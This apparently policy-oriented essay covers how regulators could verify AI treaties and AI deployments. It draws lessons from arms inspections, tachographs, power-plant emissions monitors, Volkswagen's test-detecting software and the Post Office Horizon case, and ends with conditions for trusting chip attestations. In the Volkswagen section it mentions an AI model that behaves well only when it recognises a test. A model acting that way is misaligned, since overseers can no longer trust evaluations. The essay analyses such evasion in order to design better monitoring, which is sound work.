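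Resident inspection needs a lot of people. Placing 30 inspectors at each of the 96 data centres that Epoch now tracks would take 2,880 people, whereas the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly two each, and relies on cameras and seals in between. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect recruitment to be difficult, because arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors might need to be senior AI engineers to review training code, but not to count chips.

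The resident inspectors worked every day for 13 years, but no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Perhaps the threat has deterred some cheating, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues think states hold back when the suspect has a powerful ally. For AI, they propose that unusual readings, for example from the power grid, should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Some of those readings would come from innocent sites such as smelters, but that might be tolerable, since frequent visits to such sites would make an inspection less of an insult.

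The INF model is probably best suited to chip factories and packaging plants, which are few and easy to find. Inspectors there could count new chips as they left, which is the second of Koopmanschap and Barten's tasks. They couldn't rely on watching trucks, because chips, unlike missiles, are small enough to carry out in a backpack. At a declared data centre, resident inspectors could compare the building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do, and look for rooms that might hold undeclared chips.

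In Andersson Sundén and colleagues' data, all ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national means of monitoring appear in two-party treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. Both kinds of clause are worth copying in an AI treaty. A ban on concealment would make hiding a data centre a violation in itself, even if nobody could prove what the centre had computed.

Challenge inspections are the better model for undeclared sites, provided the inspectors have good leads. With the draft AI agreement's yearly quota of 20, inspectors could visit every suspicious building if there were ten. If there were 200 and only one held the hidden chips, visiting 20 at random would give inspectors a 10% chance of visiting the right one.

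Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that inspecting AI is harder than inspecting chemical weapons because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This matters less at an undeclared site, because under the draft an unregistered cluster of 1,000 H100s is a violation whatever it is computing. Even if the host logged off every computer, as managed access allows, inspectors could still count the chips. They would have to arrive quickly, though. An operator could hardly empty a 10 MW building within the draft's 24 hours, but could remove a container holding 100 chips in that time.

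## When regulators rely on measuring devices

No government could put an inspector in every lorry or at every chimney, so regulators of road transport and power plants have long relied on devices that belong to the companies they inspect. These companies have access to the devices and a motive to falsify the readings. A developer that offers a regulator a signed record from its own chips is in much the same position.

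### Lorry drivers' hours

In the European Union, a lorry driver may normally drive for up to nine hours a day and must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel. A device called a tachograph records whether the driver follows these rules. A motion sensor on the gearbox sends signals to a unit in the cab, which stores speed, distance and time. The driver inserts a personal smart card, which ties the record to one person.

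Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), a national authority must approve a tachograph's design before the manufacturer can sell the device, a step known as type approval. The application needs certificates from three separate bodies: one for security, one for function, and one for compatibility with other tachographs. The manufacturer can choose which country to apply in, but it may apply in only one, so it can't take a rejected design to another.

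Approval covers the software as well as the hardware, and the manufacturer must notify the authority before changing either. The authority must withdraw approval if the device is found to have a general defect that makes it unsuitable. Manufacturers must also test for security flaws at least every two years, and the certification body checks that nobody could exploit a known flaw using publicly available knowledge. This standard is sensible against a haulier with a gadget bought online, but it would be low against a government that wanted to cheat on an AI treaty.

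Only approved workshops and vehicle manufacturers may install a tachograph. They seal it and any connection that someone could tamper with, such as the one between the motion sensor and the gearbox. A workshop must inspect the device at least every two years for faults and manipulation devices. If a mechanic has to break a seal to repair the lorry, the lorry must carry a written statement of when and why the seal was broken, and an approved workshop must check the tachograph and replace the seal within seven days. Hauliers pay the workshops, which gives workshops some reason to be lenient, so governments must audit at least a tenth of them without warning each year.

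A well-known way to cheat is to hold a magnet against the motion sensor, so that a moving lorry appears to be parked. Newer tachographs can compare the sensor's signal with satellite positions and record any conflict. Roadside officers can read this record by radio as the lorry passes, along with the latest attempted security breach, the longest power interruption and the dates of the last two calibrations.

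The warning helps officers decide which lorries to stop, but it can't lead to an automatic fine. Officers must delete the data within three hours unless it suggests tampering. If they still suspect manipulation after a roadside check, they can send the lorry to a workshop for a full examination. They also still stop lorries at random, which matters because a skilful manipulation would produce no warning.

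When a tachograph breaks, the driver must write down the missing hours by hand. If the lorry can't get back to base within a week, the haulier must have the device repaired on the way.

A tachograph measures driving directly, but drivers enter some of their other activities themselves. If a driver spends three hours unloading and enters it as rest, the record is false even though it is authentic, correctly stored and made by a device in perfect order.

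### Pollution from American power plants

Many American power plants must measure the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys every hour. They need an allowance for each ton they emit, so every reading affects their costs. The plants own and run the monitors themselves, under rules so detailed that the Environmental Protection Agency's guide to them, *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025), is more than 200 pages long.

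The plant first checks its own equipment, each day feeding gas of a known concentration into its monitor. If the monitor's range is 1,000 parts per million (ppm), an error of more than 50 ppm puts it "out of control", and its readings don't count until it passes again. According to J. J. Keller Compliance Network's copy of the rules, the plant must also keep written procedures for its tests and adjustments. A parallel set of rules, EPA's *40 CFR 60 Appendix F*, requires plants to send the results of such checks to the agency, which uses them to judge the quality of the emissions data.

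These daily checks could miss some errors. For example, a well-calibrated monitor will mislead if its probe sits in an unrepresentative part of the chimney. Once or twice a year, a qualified testing team therefore measures the same gas with separate instruments, in at least nine runs. The rules call this a relative accuracy test audit:

relative accuracy = (average difference + allowance for scatter) ÷ average reference reading

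Suppose that over nine runs the testers' instruments average 200 ppm and the plant's monitor averages 194, a difference of 6. If the differences in individual runs have a standard deviation of 5.2 ppm, the allowance for scatter is 2.306 × 5.2 ÷ √9, or about 4 ppm, where 2.306 is the standard statistical factor for nine runs. The relative accuracy is (6 + 4) ÷ 200, or 5%, which is within the 10% limit for sulphur dioxide.

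The monitor passes, but it reads low by more than the scatter can explain, so the plant must multiply its later readings by 1 + 6 ÷ 194, or about 1.03. This correction stops owners from gaining by using a monitor that reads slightly low. A plant whose monitor reads high can't adjust its readings down.

The rule for gaps is just as useful. eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, from the government's online copy of federal regulations, requires the plant to report a substitute value for any hour in which it burned fuel without a valid reading. For sulphur dioxide, the substitute gets harsher as the monitor's record gets worse:

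| Share of hours with valid readings | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after, for up to 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Average of the hours before and after, for up to 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | The same |
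| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | The same |

A plant that keeps its monitor working loses little from an occasional failure, but one that leaves it broken for months has to report emissions as if it were running at its dirtiest. The top row leaves some room for cheating. A plant that runs all year has 8,760 operating hours and could be missing monitor data for 438 of them without falling below 95%. If it switched the monitor off during short bursts of heavy pollution, the average of the hours on either side would understate its emissions. That would be illegal, and the plant's fuel and operating records would probably show the pattern, but the formula alone would not detect it.

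According to J. J. Keller Compliance Network, a plant can avoid substitute values by running a certified backup monitor, and the EPA can withdraw a monitor's certification after an audit.

### Volkswagen's test mode

In the Volkswagen case, the measuring instruments worked. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software recognised the test from clues such as the steering wheel's position (nobody steers a car on rollers), the speed and the length of the drive. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

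In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars they had driven on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests, so a badly made engine could hardly explain their emissions on the road.

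Regulators needed more than a year to get an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled its American diesels to fix them. Californian officials then tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

EPA responded by telling manufacturers that it would test cars under unannounced conditions. Since 2017, the European Union has required an on-road test with portable instruments as well as the laboratory test. These instruments are less exact and traffic varies, so the law at first allowed cars to emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. Regulators accepted the rougher measurement because it was harder to cheat. Since 2020, national authorities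 have also had to check cars already on sale, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations, and the European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

The same software ran in the laboratory and on the road, so its hashes would have matched if regulators had compared them. An AI model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also pass a hash comparison. In both cases, the remedy is to measure the product in ordinary use.

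### The presumption that a computer is right

Horizon was the accounting system that Britain's state-owned Post Office installed in its branches from 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed. The Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting, often with Horizon's figures as the main evidence. Faults in Horizon had produced false shortfalls. In its announcement *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the government acknowledges that hundreds of people were wrongly convicted.

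Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice explains in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In principle, a defendant who finds evidence of a fault can make the prosecution prove that the system worked. But a sub-postmaster saw only the total on a screen, while the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, had the records of known errors. Fujitsu's staff could also alter a branch's accounts remotely.

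The law had once been stricter. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made computer evidence inadmissible unless someone could show that the computer had been operating properly (Christie, 2023, *The Law Commission and section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*). In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed repealing the section without replacing it. Two of its reasons were that the section did not address the main causes of inaccuracy and that advances in technology made it increasingly hard to comply with (*Law relating to computer generated evidence*, 2024, slides from BCS, the British computing society). The repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

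The first reason has some merit. A computer can work exactly as designed and still give a wrong total because the design is wrong, so a certificate that it was working properly might not have exposed Horizon's faults. But the repeal left defendants to find those faults themselves. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Law Commission's conclusions were wrong.

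In 2019 a group of sub-postmasters proved their case in the High Court, where the judge found the early version of Horizon "not remotely robust". The Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose its problems. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

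The presumption was therefore only part of the cause. Defendants could have rebutted it if the Post Office had disclosed the faults it knew about. But the presumption meant that prosecutors did not have to prove there were no faults, even if they had not looked for any.

Reform has been slow. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed making prosecutors show that their hardware and software were reliable, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Her March redraft would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew it because the government preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, according to Parallel Parliament. In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned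 for the sub-postmasters, cited a minister's letter about countries with stricter rules, such as Germany, where systems must pass formal tests before courts rely on their output. He said that criminal justice continued to function in those countries.

The bill became law in May as the *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (UK Parliament, 2026). The committee that writes the procedure rules met the next month, but computer evidence was not on its agenda. The minutes, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), record that members agreed their rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so by the same reasoning new rules may not be able to remove it, though they could probably require prosecutors to disclose known faults.

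### Authentic records and accurate records

In American federal courts, anyone who offers a machine's record as evidence must show that it is authentic, meaning that it is what they claim it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, they can do this by describing the process that made the record and showing that the process gives accurate results. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person's written certificate to replace a live witness. Rule 902(14) does the same for copied data, which an expert usually checks by comparing its hash with the original's. The other side can still argue that the record is irrelevant or wrong.

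Authentication was not designed for systems that draw conclusions. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried's argument that courts should test AI evidence for reliability instead. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) explains that a proposed Rule 707 responds to the worry that a party might introduce an AI system's output through a certificate, or through a technician who only pressed the button, and nobody could cross-examine the system about how it reached its answer.

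The committee's latest draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, and would give the other side notice. In exceptional cases a court could accept other proof. Some public commenters thought there was no problem yet to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee decided to study the draft further.

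Because of this distinction, courts could treat an attested test's signature and its score differently. The chip's signature involves no prediction or judgement, so the draft rule probably would not cover it, and a certificate might be enough to authenticate it. But in the Cambridge prototype, a small model classified replies as toxic or not. The resulting score looks like a product of AI, and under the draft a court would normally want an expert to defend it.

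European Union law goes further and presumes certain facts. A qualified electronic signature, which a person makes with certified equipment and a certificate from a supervised provider, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. When a company uses the equivalent, a qualified electronic seal, courts presume that the data came from that company and that nobody has changed it. They also presume that the date and time on a qualified timestamp are accurate and that the timestamped data is intact.

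An ordinary chip attestation gets none of these presumptions, because chipmakers do not normally issue qualified certificates for it. A court still can't reject it merely for being electronic. A developer could have a qualified provider timestamp the record, which would be good evidence that it existed by that date. None of these presumptions covers whether the contents are true. A valid qualified seal on every Horizon total would not have made the totals correct.

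### Seven conditions, and one chip

Suppose a regulator asks the company behind the hypothetical chatbot for pharmacists whether its customers were using the tested model on 1 June. The company sends a record that one chip in its own data centre signed that day. The record contains the chip's identity, its firmware version, a random number the regulator supplied and a hash of the model's weights. The hash matches the one from the safety test in March.

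The four cases suggest seven conditions that such a record should meet before a regulator relies on it:

| Condition | Case that supports it | The chatbot company's record |
|---|---|---|
| A defined measurement | Tachographs measure driving directly, but not rest | Partly met: the hash identifies the weights but not the instructions or filter |
| An approved device | An authority approves each tachograph design and can withdraw approval | Not met: no regulator approves AI chips for this purpose |
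| Independent calibration | Separate instruments find errors that a power plant's own checks miss | Not met, though an inspector could arrange it |
| Tamper reporting | Tachographs report power cuts and attempted breaches | Weak: the record shows the firmware version but not whether someone has opened the server |
| A rule for missing readings | Power plants must report substitute values | Not met: the record covers one chip at one moment |
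| A right to challenge | Sub-postmasters could not see Horizon's error records | Depends on what the company and chipmaker must disclose |
| A second source of evidence | On-road tests exposed Volkswagen | Not met by the record, but available |

Approval would take the longest to arrange. A regulator could publish a list of acceptable chips and firmware versions and remove any that researchers broke. The approval should probably also specify who may hold the server, since commercial enclaves don't resist physical attacks.

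An inspector could calibrate the chip even though a hash is either right or wrong. The inspector could load a harmless model with a known hash and check that the chip reports it correctly, then change the chatbot's other settings one at a time and note which changes don't appear in the record.

The missing readings are the largest gap in the company's evidence. If 200 chips serve the chatbot, the record covers one of them, or 0.5%, at a single instant. A regulator could require regular records from every chip and count each hour a chip goes without one as an hour of running an untested model. In June, 200 chips account for 144,000 chip-hours. If ten chips sent nothing all month, 7,200 of those hours, or 5%, would count as untested. The regulator could set a limit on that share, above which the company would have to stop claiming that its service used the tested model.

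A limit on training could use a harsher version that counts a chip as running at full speed whenever it stops reporting. An H100 would then add about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for each day without reports, and 1,000 of them would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. That would be unfair to operators whose chips had really failed, so they should be able to offer backup evidence, such as power readings from a sensor they don't control.

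If the hashes had not matched, the company might challenge the record by blaming a firmware fault, and it would have engineers and access to the machine to help make its case. A patient harmed by the chatbot's advice might want to challenge a record that did match, but would have no engineers and no access. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron raised this problem about computer evidence in general, asking how people could make their case without proper access to the system. A fair rule would not presume that the record is right, and would require the company to disclose its logs, the measured software and any faults it knew of. It would also require disclosure from the chipmaker, which is likely to know most about flaws in the chip, as Fujitsu did about flaws in Horizon.

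As a second source of evidence, the regulator could question the chatbot through ordinary customer accounts and compare its replies with those from a copy of the tested version. Like an on-road test, this would be less exact than the laboratory method, but it could reveal a changed instruction or filter. If the replies differed, or if chips stopped sending records, the regulator should send an inspector before considering a fine, as European officers do when a passing lorry sends a warning.
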